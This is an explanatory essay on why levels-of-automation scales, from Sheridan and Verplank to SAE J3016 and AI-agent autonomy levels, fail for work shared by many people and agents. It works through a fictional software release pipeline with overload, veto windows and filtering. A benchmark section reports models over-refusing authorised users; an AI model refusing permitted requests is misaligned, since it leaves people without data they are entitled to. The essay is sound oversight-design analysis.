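# Why single-operator automation scales fail to describe work shared by many people and AI agents

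## Levels of automation and the setting they were written for

A level of automation is a rank on a scale of ways to divide a task between one human and one machine. The scale runs from the human doing all of the work to the machine doing all of it without having to tell anyone. Engineers have used such scales since the late 1970s for remote-controlled vehicles, aircraft and cars. More recently, researchers have drawn up autonomy levels for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat.

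Companies now give a good deal of work to people and agents together, and they may want to describe that work with a level of automation too. Whether that makes sense depends on the situation the scales describe. Originally, that situation was narrow, with one person at a console operating a mechanical arm under water.

### One operator and one undersea arm

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), at the Man-Machine Systems Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* is about how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person runs from somewhere safer.

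At the time, human divers were close to their depth limit, and the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was alarming. No robot could do a one-off job by itself, but computers were getting smaller and cheaper every year. The obvious compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine alone for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person watches and sometimes takes control or reprograms the computer.

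A student at the lab, T. L. Brooks, was building such a system, called SUPERMAN. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator moved the arm to the nut and pressed a button to record the position. Other buttons added steps to the program, which were to grip with a given force, turn half a revolution, and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt and the program repeated. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

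The operator can sensibly ask how much to leave to the computer, and the question has a fairly definite answer because nobody else is working the arm and the nut is either on or off.

### The ten levels

Most people know the scale from a later version. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave each level a single line. In plain words:

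1. The computer gives no help. The human makes every decision and carries it out.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
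8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The steps between levels change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the quality of the advice changes, but the human still acts. If the human does not answer, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the human has no say beforehand, and the levels differ mostly in what the human learns afterwards.

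The scale did not always have ten levels. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, listed nine and left out the one where the computer decides whether to report.

### What the short list left out

The 1978 table was richer because it presented each level as a small workflow. Sheridan and Verplank listed the human's functions in one column and the computer's in another, with arrows joining the two. At level 5, for instance, the human asks for options, the computer finds them and selects one, the human approves, and the computer starts the action. A reader could see what each party needed from the other before it could go on.

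The 2000 version has one line per level and no arrows. The computer is the subject of every line, and the human mainly approves, vetoes or receives a report. Some of the content also changed. At level 6 in the 1978 version, the computer informed the human in plenty of time to stop the action, whereas in the 2000 version the human has a restricted time to veto it. This is a large difference for anyone who has to do the vetoing, but the level number is the same in both versions.

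Returning to the old table would not solve the problem, because it had only two columns, one for a human and one for a computer, and covered a single elementary decision. If a third column were added for a second person, the levels would no longer form a single ordered scale, since the second person might approve what the first had already vetoed. Parasuraman and colleagues refined the scale by letting a system have a different level at each of four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), but their version still describes one human and one computer.

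### How the form spread

The short list was widely repeated, perhaps because it was easy to present. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, includes a table of levels from high to low. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman admits that he repeated the one-dimensional picture in his own textbook. He also recalls Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

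The best-known levels of automation today are the ones for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, publishes them as document J3016. The first edition, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), defined only the top three levels in detail. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind the levels.

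SAE starts from the "dynamic driving task", meaning everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. If something breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, a person or the system must perform the "fallback", which means either continuing to drive or bringing the car to a safe stop. The levels depend on which parts of the driving task and fallback the person does and which the system does.

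| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system (one each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

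This is more like the 1978 table than the 2000 list because it shows which party does which part of the job. But every cell contains only a driver, a system or one of each.

SAE assigns a level to a feature, not to the whole car, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 4 parking feature. The manufacturer determines the level from its design intent, and no test can establish it. If the person behind the wheel falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature, the feature is still Level 3 and that person still has the role of taking over. The level describes the roles the designer expects people to play, which may differ from what they do.

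SAE also holds that the levels are names, not ranks. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and there is no Level 2.5. Shneiderman in effect disagrees, since he treats the driving levels as another version of the old trade-off in which more automation means less human control. Both are partly right. SAE's definitions are consistent with its claim that the levels don't rank merit or sophistication. But the system takes over one column after another down the table, so the levels are ordered at least by how much driving is left for the human.

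The wording of the newest edition suggests that SAE has noticed people reading the level numbers as a ranking. In 2021 the top three levels were called "conditional", "high" and "full" driving automation, which sound like ranks. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) instead describes what the human must still do. Level 4, for example, is now automated driving under defined conditions in which no human driving is needed to mitigate risk.

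### What a scale is good for

A scale gives people a common vocabulary. SAE lists this among the purposes of J3016, along with helping lawmakers decide which systems a rule covers, and lawmakers have used the levels this way. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International in 2021 that the industry looks to the levels for citation in laws, regulations and standards. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports the final text of China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. SAE states that J3016 is not itself a safety standard, but a regulator can use the levels to identify which systems must meet a requirement and then write the requirement separately.

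A scale also forces a designer to choose openly. Engineers had traditionally given each task either to the human or to the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), and the levels in between came into discussion as a way to keep the operator involved. Sheridan makes much the same point when he says that the long argument over whether pilots and controllers should stay "in the loop" is about which level to use, rather than a yes-or-no matter. A team that has to pick between levels 5 and 6 has to decide what happens when nobody answers, which it might never have discussed without the scale.

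The scales also work badly for some purposes. Shneiderman reports that the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that levels of autonomy had been unproductive as the scientific grounding for a development roadmap. This is a fair criticism of treating the top of the scale as a goal, but a much weaker one of using the scale as a vocabulary.

### A software release function

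A function is a continuing job that an organisation must get done, such as releasing software, and it involves many tasks, people and systems. A task is one piece of a function, with a beginning and an end, such as testing one change to the code.

A fictional company releases 1,000 software changes a week, of which 20 have a serious fault. The numbers are also invented, to keep the arithmetic easy. A product manager writes a request, such as letting customers pay in a second currency. A lead agent divides the request among coding agents, which write the code. A testing agent runs tests on each change, a reviewing agent reads it for mistakes, and a release agent publishes it to customers. An approving engineer decides the cases that reach her. On-call engineers, working in two shifts, deal with anything that breaks in use.

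Assigning a level to one link in this chain is easy. When the engineer approves a change and the release agent then publishes it, they are working at level 5 for that change. But assigning a level to the whole function requires assuming that there is one human, one machine and one task, as there was with the undersea arm.

The assumption of one human was already questionable in cockpits. Sheridan discusses the Asiana Airlines flight that struck the seawall at San Francisco airport in 2013. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and an observer were all in the cockpit, and none of them noticed that the autothrottle had switched to a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. Yet the scale in the same article includes only a single "human". In the release function, the product manager, the approving engineer and the on-call engineers each see a different part of the work, and they may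 never be in the same room.

With more than one machine, it is unclear whose level the scale measures. The lead agent directs the coding agents and the reviewing agent checks what they produce, but none of the ten levels covers a computer that approves another computer's work. SAE met a milder version of this problem with driverless fleets. Somebody has to check that the cars are ready, send them out and handle emergencies. SAE notes that one party or several may do this dispatching, but the car is Level 4 however the operator splits the work.

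Brooks's program had one task, which ended when the nut came off, whereas the release function is ongoing. Hundreds of changes are in progress at once, and some of them touch the same code. A fault that the release agent publishes during one shift may not appear until the next, when the engineer who encounters it had no part in approving the change.

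## What a level number means when many people and agents share the work

A level of automation is defined only for a particular human *h*, machine *m* and task *t*. It is a value L(*h*, *m*, *t*) from 1 to 10. For example, L = 5 for the approving engineer, the release agent and the task of publishing one change.

The release function is a network of such triples. The product manager and the lead agent form one when they turn a request into a plan. The approving engineer and the release agent form another for each change, as do an on-call engineer and the release agent whenever they have to roll back a faulty change. Two triples are connected if one depends on what the other produces, or if the work in one constrains the work in the other.

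The ten-level scale can assign a number to each triple that contains a person. It has no rule for combining those numbers into a level for the whole network, and the obvious rules don't work.

### Whose level it is

Suppose the release agent publishes the change that lets customers pay in a second currency. The engineer approved it, so for her the agent worked at level 5. The product manager had no say but automatically gets a message afterwards, which is level 7. The on-call engineer on the night shift finds out only by asking, which is level 8. One action by one agent therefore has three different levels. When the lead agent hands a piece of work to a coding agent, there is no *h*, so L is undefined.

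The company could count only the person with the most say and call the change level 5. That would describe the engineer's position correctly but leave out the on-call engineer, who has to repair the damage if the change is faulty. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination* (2025) distinguishes three things that a level combines: whether someone can perform a function, is permitted to perform it, and is accountable for the outcome. The on-call engineer is accountable for keeping the service working but has no authority over which changes go into it.

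This mismatch can occur even with one person. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a Georgia Tech report to NASA, Johnson simulated an airliner's descent under four ways of dividing the work between the pilot and the automation. In the most automated version, the automation receives air traffic control's instructions directly and flies the aircraft, while the pilot handles the flaps, landing gear and checklists. Nobody explicitly assigns the pilot to watch the automation, but the pilot is still responsible for noticing when something is wrong. Johnson counted this monitoring as extra work created by the division of labour. In the release function, the same kind of monitoring falls to people on another shift.

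### Ranks do not average

The company might instead give every triple a level and take the average. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set out a similar procedure for unmanned vehicles in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*. They split a mission into subtasks, score each subtask on several measures, and average the scores upwards into one for the whole mission. In their worked example, on the complexity of a reconnaissance mission, one subtask scores 6 and 8 on two measures with weights of 1 and 1.2, so its combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. They apply the same procedure to a vehicle's independence from humans.

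Averaging levels assumes that all steps on the scale are the same size. On the ten-level scale, the step from 2 to 3 shortens a list of options, while the step from 5 to 6 allows the computer to act when nobody has answered. There is no reason to think these steps are equal. The levels only give an order, so any numbering that keeps the order is just as good, but the averages change with the numbering.

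Sheridan's nine-level version shows that average levels depend on how the scale is numbered. Suppose one function has triples at levels 10, 10 and 1, and another has triples at 7, 7 and 6. The averages are 7 and 6.7, so the first function looks more automated. If the top level is numbered 9 instead of 10, the averages become 6.3 and 6.7, and the second function looks more automated even though the work hasn't changed.

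Huang and colleagues themselves noted that using the minimum score is sometimes better than using the average, since a vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out complex behaviour, however high its behaviour score. Their working group also generally agreed that a single number was too simple to describe a whole system.

Taking the minimum or maximum of a set of ranks is valid. A company could, for example, enforce the clear rule that "nothing in the release function runs above level 5." However, the rule covers each triple separately, and some faults come from the connections between triples.

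For instance, one coding agent changes how the shop rounds prices in the second currency, and another changes how it adds up invoices. Each change works alone, but together they overcharge customers. The engineer may have approved both at level 5 after carefully reading each one. L applies to one task at a time, so it can't describe a fault caused by how two tasks interact.

A change in one triple can also affect the work in another without altering the second triple's level. If the coding agents start to work with less supervision and produce twice as many changes, the engineer stays at level 5 but has twice as many to approve. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) describes a case of this in the US military, which had added autonomy to its vehicles without explicitly considering the consequences for the overall system. The staff and training needed to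 use the new capabilities in difficult missions made the operating costs unsustainable.

### One engineer and a thousand changes

Suppose all 1,000 weekly changes in the fictional company need the engineer's approval, and each takes her 3 minutes. Approving them all would take 50 hours, but she works 40 hours a week. At level 5, the 200 changes she can't get to have to wait, so the backlog grows by 200 every week.

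The company might respond by moving to level 6, where the release agent publishes each change after 10 minutes unless she vetoes it. Over a 40-hour week, 25 changes arrive each hour and need 75 minutes of review. She can review at most 20 an hour, so at least five an hour go out unreviewed. If she catches every fault in the changes she reviews, and the week's 20 faulty changes are spread evenly, four still reach customers.

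This result assumes she skips any change she can't finish reviewing in time. If she reviews every change in order, she has much less control. A change arrives every 2.4 minutes and takes her 3 to review, so she falls another 0.6 minutes behind with each one. She finishes the twelfth review 9.6 minutes after the change arrives, and the thirteenth after 10.2 minutes, when the change is already live. From then on, less than 40 minutes into the day, every veto comes too late, even though she is working just as hard and the level is still 6.

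If five engineers share the queue, each has 15 minutes of review per hour, and they can easily look at everything. The level is again 6. What has changed is the load on each reviewer:

load = (changes per hour × minutes per review) / (60 × number of reviewers)

The load is 1.25 for one engineer and 0.25 for five. Some vetoes must lapse when the load is above 1, whatever order people work in, and some may lapse even at lower loads if changes arrive in bunches. If all 25 changes arrive at the start of the hour, each of the five engineers takes five and finishes three within the 10 minutes, so ten changes go out unreviewed. A level 6 description specifies that there is a veto window, but not how many changes arrive, how long a review takes or how many people are reviewing.

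In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a practitioner's essay on coding agents, Osmani (2026) warns of approval fatigue, where every approval starts to feel the same whatever is at stake, and of long review queues once a manager agent runs the others. Osmani argues that a single scale can't classify work with many agents, and proposes separate axes for how far one agent may go alone and for how many agents are running and who coordinates them. This is an improvement, but neither axis includes the number of reviewers, so the same agents would be at the same point whether one engineer or five reviewed their work.

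### Conflicting instructions

So far the people in the example have agreed. But the product manager may tell the release agent to publish the second-currency change on Friday, while an on-call engineer tells it to leave the payment code alone until Monday. Level 5 calls for the human's approval, but here one human has approved and another has refused.

An agent's principal is a person it acts for. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, handle more than one principal. The paper points out that developers mostly train these models on conversations with a single user. When several people write to a model, the software usually puts their words into one user's message with their names attached.

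Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, has three parts:

- **Instructions.** Simulated colleagues with authority ranks send requests, some of which conflict. The model has to choose which to accept, and a separate test measures whether it carries instructions out correctly.
- **Access.** The model guards something restricted, such as salary data. It should give the data to authorised people and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claim authorisation.
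- **Meetings.** The model has to find a time that suits all required participants, who may not mention all their constraints at first.

Yang and colleagues ran 26 models. These are the results for four of the strongest, where 100 is a perfect score:

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Refusing the unauthorised | Serving the authorised | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
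| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

The score for choosing instructions falls when a model accepts something it should refuse or refuses something it should accept. Most of these models did very well on it. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked restricted information, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to it. Its score for carrying out instructions fell from 94.2 when users' requests were compatible to 86.8 when they clashed. Claude Sonnet 5 protected information almost perfectly in the first round of a conversation (99.7) but less well by the tenth (91.1).

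These scores could be due to tasks that are hard even with one principal, so Yang and colleagues reran parts of the benchmark with a single principal on four models, most of them older. For the meetings, they kept the same participants and calendars but had one organiser speak for everybody. Success rose for every model, by 15 to 32 points. In both versions the agent gathers the constraints and settles the time itself, so its level of automation is the same.

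The other comparisons gave mixed results. When the other people left the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at refusing an unauthorised person (from 78.3 to 89.6), but GPT-5.2 became much worse (from 100 to 68.1). In the test of conflicting instructions, showing models only one top-ranked user's request helped two of them, made no real difference to a third and hurt the fourth. The number of principals therefore affects what an agent does, but having more of them does not always make it perform worse.

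The exact scores deserve less weight than the comparisons. The colleagues were simulated, and using a weaker model to play them lowered meeting success by 3 to 28 points. Newer models may also do better.

Yang and colleagues also gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title, and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models coped, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points. The same mismatch between title and authority arises in the release function when an on-call engineer is junior to the product manager but is allowed to stop a release during an outage.

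In Muses-Bench, the model receives a ranking of the people. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), another benchmark of conflicting instructions, also supplies a ranking, which it assigns at random. A company has to decide for itself who outranks whom on which question, even after it sets the release agent to level 5.

### Levels for each pair

A defender of levels can reply that each pair of user and agent in a chain can have its own level, so nobody needs to average them into one number for the whole function. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) supports this reply. It defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request for its services, whether a human or another AI, so even a pair with no human in it can have a level. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialist medical agent, the person is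 the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

Their five levels are the roles a user can have:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads the work and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over.
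4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a consequential action signed off.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each step. This suits an organisation, which could choose a level for each pair of person and agent according to how serious a mistake there would be.

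*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer submits the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The body runs its own tests, then issues the certificate or asks for changes. The developer must renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

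To find an agent's level, an evaluator first lets it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs to do so determines its level. This method is hard to reconcile with the claim that level and capability are separate, since a more capable agent will need less help and so get a higher level, even if its designer meant it to ask the user.

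Certificates could help engineers choose agents that work well together. Feng and colleagues expect a system made only of level 1 agents to stall because every agent would wait for instructions. They expect a system made only of level 5 agents to be hard to steer or debug because the agents would rarely communicate. They think a mixture, or many level 2 agents, would be more useful. Their view is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

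In the release function, the pairs might look like this:

| User | Agent | Task | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Lead agent | Planning the feature | Consultant |
| Lead agent | Coding agent | Writing one change | Approver |
| Lead agent | Testing agent | Testing one change | Observer |
| Lead agent | Release agent | Publishing one change | Observer |

The table improves on a single number because it shows that an agent signs off the code, and a manager who dislikes that can change one row. It also covers the pairs that had no value on the ten-level scale.

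But the approving engineer is missing from the table. She didn't make the initial request, so by Feng and colleagues' definition she isn't the release agent's user, although she can stop any release. The on-call engineers are missing for the same reason. The company could stretch the definition and add a row for each of them, but then the release agent would have several users with different roles, and the table would need a rule for when they disagree.

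Letting the user be an AI also has a drawback. An agent that needs its user's approval is at level 4 whether the user is the engineer or the lead agent. Every agent below the lead agent could therefore hold a level 4 certificate without a person ever approving anything they do. A company that wants human approval has to record separately which users are human. If it relies on agents for approval, it also needs to know whether they miss the same faults as the agents they check.

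A level number also doesn't show that the engineer is overloaded. Even with a row of her own, she would be listed as an approver whether she had 10 changes a week to review or 1,000. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", but as an open question about one user and one agent. A certificate covers the agent, so an agent that asks for approval every time would pass even if nobody had time to answer.

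### What the team has to be capable of

*Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* observes that methods for dividing work between people and machines almost always compare the strengths of one human with those of one machine. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) considers the whole team instead. It requires each member, human or automated, to be capable of each function it receives, and also of all its functions taken together. The engineer meets the first requirement because she can review any change in 3 minutes, but she fails the second because she has 50 hours of reviews.

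Her total must also include work that nobody had to do before. Feigh and Pritchett distinguish taskwork, which achieves the team's goals, from teamwork, which coordinates the members, and note that dividing up taskwork creates teamwork. A programmer who wrote both the rounding code and the invoice code would probably notice that they clash. Once the company splits the job between two coding agents, somebody has to compare their changes, and somebody has to tell the night shift what went out during the day. No row in the table assigns these jobs to anyone. If the company noticed them, it could add them as tasks with their own levels.

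Feigh and Pritchett want designers to make these choices early, before they build the technology and its interfaces. They also warn that many important properties of a division of work appear only in a detailed simulation or in actual operation, especially where the members' work is tightly coupled. In the veto queue, for example, five engineers at level 6 seem to be enough, but when 25 changes arrive at once, ten go through unreviewed. The company could discover this with little effort by replaying the arrival times of last month's changes.

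## The four-stage model applied to work split across agents

A single level of automation can be misleading even with one person and one machine. If the machine finds and interprets all the information but the person makes every decision, one level can't describe both parts of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore gave each of their four stages its own level. Since different parties can do different stages, their model looks better suited than a single scale to a chain of people and agents.

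### Four stages with separate levels

The stages follow a simplified account of how a person handles information:

- **Information acquisition** is gathering data. A machine can do a little of this by pointing a sensor, more by highlighting some items, and more still by filtering, so that the operator sees only what it selects.
- **Information analysis** is drawing conclusions from the data, such as predicting an aircraft's path.
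- **Decision selection** is choosing what to do. The ten levels apply most directly to this stage.
- **Action implementation** is doing it. A photocopier that sorts and staples pages automates more of the action than one that only sorts them.

*The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024), written at Airbus, uses the same four stages, with levels from 0 to 5, to rate a tool that works out the order in which aircraft should land. The tool scores 3 for acquisition, 5 for analysis, 2 for decision and 0 for action, because the air traffic controller still gives the pilots their instructions. Rating each stage separately lets a designer who wants to automate more say which stage should change.

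### The design procedure

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a procedure for choosing the levels:

1. Decide which of the four stages to automate.
2. Choose a provisional level for each.
3. Check the choice against the primary criteria, which concern the human's performance. These are mental workload, situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next), complacency (failing to check a machine that is usually right) and loss of skill.
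4. Adjust the levels, then check them against secondary criteria, mainly how reliable the automation is and how costly a wrong decision or action would be.
5. Repeat until the levels are acceptable on both sets of criteria.

Their main example is air traffic control. They accept high levels of automation for acquiring and analyzing information if the automation is reliable, and for making decisions where little is at risk. For riskier decisions, they would let the computer recommend an option but not carry it out, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale.

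This is more useful than picking a number from a list, because it makes a designer consider how the automation will affect the operator. But the primary criteria are about one operator, so the designer has to know who that is.

### Who does each stage of a release

For a single change in the release function, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Running the tests | Testing agent |
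| Analysis | Reading the code for mistakes | Reviewing agent |
| Decision | Choosing whether the change goes out | Approving engineer |
| Action | Publishing the change | Release agent |

The table is a reasonable first description, and it shows at a glance that a person makes the decision. However, it presents the work as four separate stages in sequence. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that their stages were a simplification, because in most tasks the stages overlap in time and people act partly to perceive more.

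The same is true of a release. When a test fails, a coding agent edits the code and the testing agent runs the test again, so one agent's action produces another's information. Publishing a change can also show whether it works. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, often release a change in steps and watch the logs for trouble. When a release agent does this, it's hard to say whether it is acting or acquiring information, and it is probably doing both.

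Work can also move from one stage to another when people use its output differently, even if the work itself stays the same. Meta has a machine-learning model that scores how likely each code change is to cause a serious incident. If a reviewer sees the score as a warning, the model is doing analysis. In Meta's automated review system, RADAR, the score also helps determine whether a change can skip human review, so the same calculation is now part of the decision. A company that recorded the model only under "analysis" would miss its role in that decision.

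Ruscio and colleagues report that even experts can have trouble assigning functions to stages and levels. In a cockpit, they at least have a single pilot as a reference point, but when several agents share the work, the stage also depends on whose task the analyst is describing.

### 950 changes passed and 50 sent to the engineer

The company can't have its engineer review all 1,000 changes each week, so suppose the reviewing agent passes 950 straight to the release agent and sends her the other 50. She must approve each of those 50 before it can go out. At 3 minutes per change, this takes her 2.5 hours a week instead of the 50 hours needed to review all 1,000.

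For the changes sent to her, the decision stage is at level 5, because the computer acts only if she approves. But 95% of the week's changes go out with no human decision, which puts them at level 7 or higher, depending on whether anyone is told about them afterwards. If the reviewing agent became more lenient and sent her only one change a week, that change would still be at level 5, but 99.9% of changes would go out without her approval.

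A third way to count is by faults. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's scoring model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If the reviewing agent also catches 60% but flags only 5% of changes, then 12 of the 20 faulty changes are among the engineer's 50, and the other 8 are among the 950.

| Cases counted | Total | Reach the engineer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
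| Changes sent to her | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All changes | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

All three percentages are correct, and a company could honestly report any of them. The 60% figure matters most for safety but is the hardest to know, because nobody reads the 950.

The reviewing agent also limits how many faulty changes the engineer can stop. If it sends her a share *r* of the faulty changes and she recognises a share *e* of those, together they stop *r* × *e* of the faults. With *r* = 0.6, she can't stop more than 12 of the 20, however good she is. Even if she spent her whole week on the 50 changes, or 48 minutes on each, the other 8 faulty changes would still go out.

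The filter is hard to place in the four-stage model. It is acquisition for the engineer, since it selects what she sees, but it also decides what happens to 950 of the company's changes. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) has a Level 0 for AI that acquires and analyses information without any link to decision-making. The reviewing agent would not qualify, even if the company described it as a tool for sorting information.

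Ruscio and colleagues partly address this in how they grade filtering. At level 2, filtering follows the operator's settings. At level 3, the system or its designers set the criteria, but the operator can change them. At level 4, the operator can see the criteria but not change them, and at level 5 the operator can do neither. The company could use these levels to tell whether the engineer has any control over what reaches her, but someone else may have that control. Each organisation within Meta can set its own risk threshold, so the person who decides how much human review happens may not be one of the reviewers.

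The engineer also can't tell from the criteria how many faulty changes the agent misses. To estimate that, she could review a random 100 of the 950 changes each week, which would take 5 hours. She would find about 0.8 faulty changes a week on average (8 × 100 / 950), so even a rough estimate would take a couple of months of samples.

The filter affects the primary criteria too. It solves the engineer's workload problem but may make her worse at the remaining work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated work reduces the skill and familiarity that oversight requires. An engineer who sees only the 50 oddest changes may lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like. The on-call engineers have to repair faults in code that no person has read. Their workload and situation awareness depend on a filter that nobody chose with them in mind, so the company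 would have to check the criteria separately for each person the filter affects.

### Which cases a regulator counts

Regulators can't leave the choice of cases open. EASA's 2024 concept paper bases its AI levels on the four stages but gives each system a single level, the highest that applies. This rule avoids averaging and is a cautious way to decide how much evidence a developer must provide.

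EASA also tells developers to start from the high-level tasks that people perform with a system when they classify it, rather than splitting it into small functions. Otherwise, a function that nobody is supposed to supervise could raise the system's level.

The rule could arguably classify the release function in two ways. If the engineer's task is to decide which changes go out, the 950 changes count, and the system is at Level 3, where people have little or no part in the operation. If her task is to decide the cases the reviewing agent sends her, only those 50 cases count, and the system is at Level 2A because she makes the decisions and the release agent carries them out. The 2024 guidance covered only Levels 1 and 2, so the wording of her task could have determined whether the guidance applied. In June 2026, EASA opened a consultation on a new issue of the guidance that extends to Level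 3.

### Several parties at one stage

RADAR shows that many arrangements can coexist at one stage. An AI-written change that passes RADAR's checks enters the codebase after a delay during which a person can still reject it, which is close to level 6. Someone who writes a change themselves may be able to add it immediately and have a colleague review it later, or skip the colleague's review if the change passes stricter checks. Changes that fail the checks go to a human reviewer.

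People can also approve a rule instead of each change. Some of Meta's tools make mechanical edits, such as reorganising the lines that load other code, by following fully specified rules. Once the company has vetted such a tool, it can accept all the tool's edits without reviewing each one. Whether a human decided on those edits depends on whether one approval can count as a decision on thousands of changes.

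RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them (62%) into the codebase. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. RADAR selects low-risk changes, so a lower rate is expected, and Adams and colleagues do not present the comparison as causal. Still, this is good evidence that a company can run several levels of automation at one stage on a large scale, and no single level for the decision stage would describe what Meta does.

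Several people can also share the decision about one change. Suppose the company has two approving engineers, each of whom approves 20% of faulty changes, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, a faulty change goes out 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If either one's approval is enough, and both review every change, it goes out 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The decision stage is at level 5 in both cases, because the computer waits for human approval. The ninefold difference comes from the rule for combining the approvals, which the four-stage model does not represent.

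### Using the stages as questions

Parasuraman and colleagues have a good reply to much of this, which is that they meant the model to guide a designer's questions and did not claim that it prescribes what to automate in every system. They claim slightly more in the abstract, where they say the model offers "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. Wickens (2017) defended the approach against doubts about its use in design in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*.

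The four-stage model is useful as a set of questions about the release function. Asking who decides about each change reveals the 950 changes that the engineer never sees. But if the company records only one party and one automation level for each stage, the result doesn't describe the whole function.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents, suggests further questions for a designer. The first is what information a check needs and whether the agent's own logs can supply it. The next are who checks and how often, and the last is who may revise the goal. Suppose the logs show that a coding agent rounded prices up and that every test passed. The logs would look the same whether or not the product manager had wanted prices rounded up, so neither a second agent nor the engineer can tell from them what she wanted. Somebody has to consult her or her original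 request.

Li and colleagues also give a formula for how often to check. Divide an agent's run into units, such as one round of editing and testing, and let *p* be the lowest probability that a unit is correct when all the earlier ones were. The probability that *L* units in a row are correct is then at least *p*^*L*. If the company wants this to be at least *τ*, the longest stretch between checks is

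*L** = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

For *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, this gives 13 units. If the company raises *τ* to 0.9, it gives only 2. The formula is cautious, since an agent may correct an earlier mistake by itself, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of *p*. But it gives a frequency for checks, which a level 5 label leaves out.

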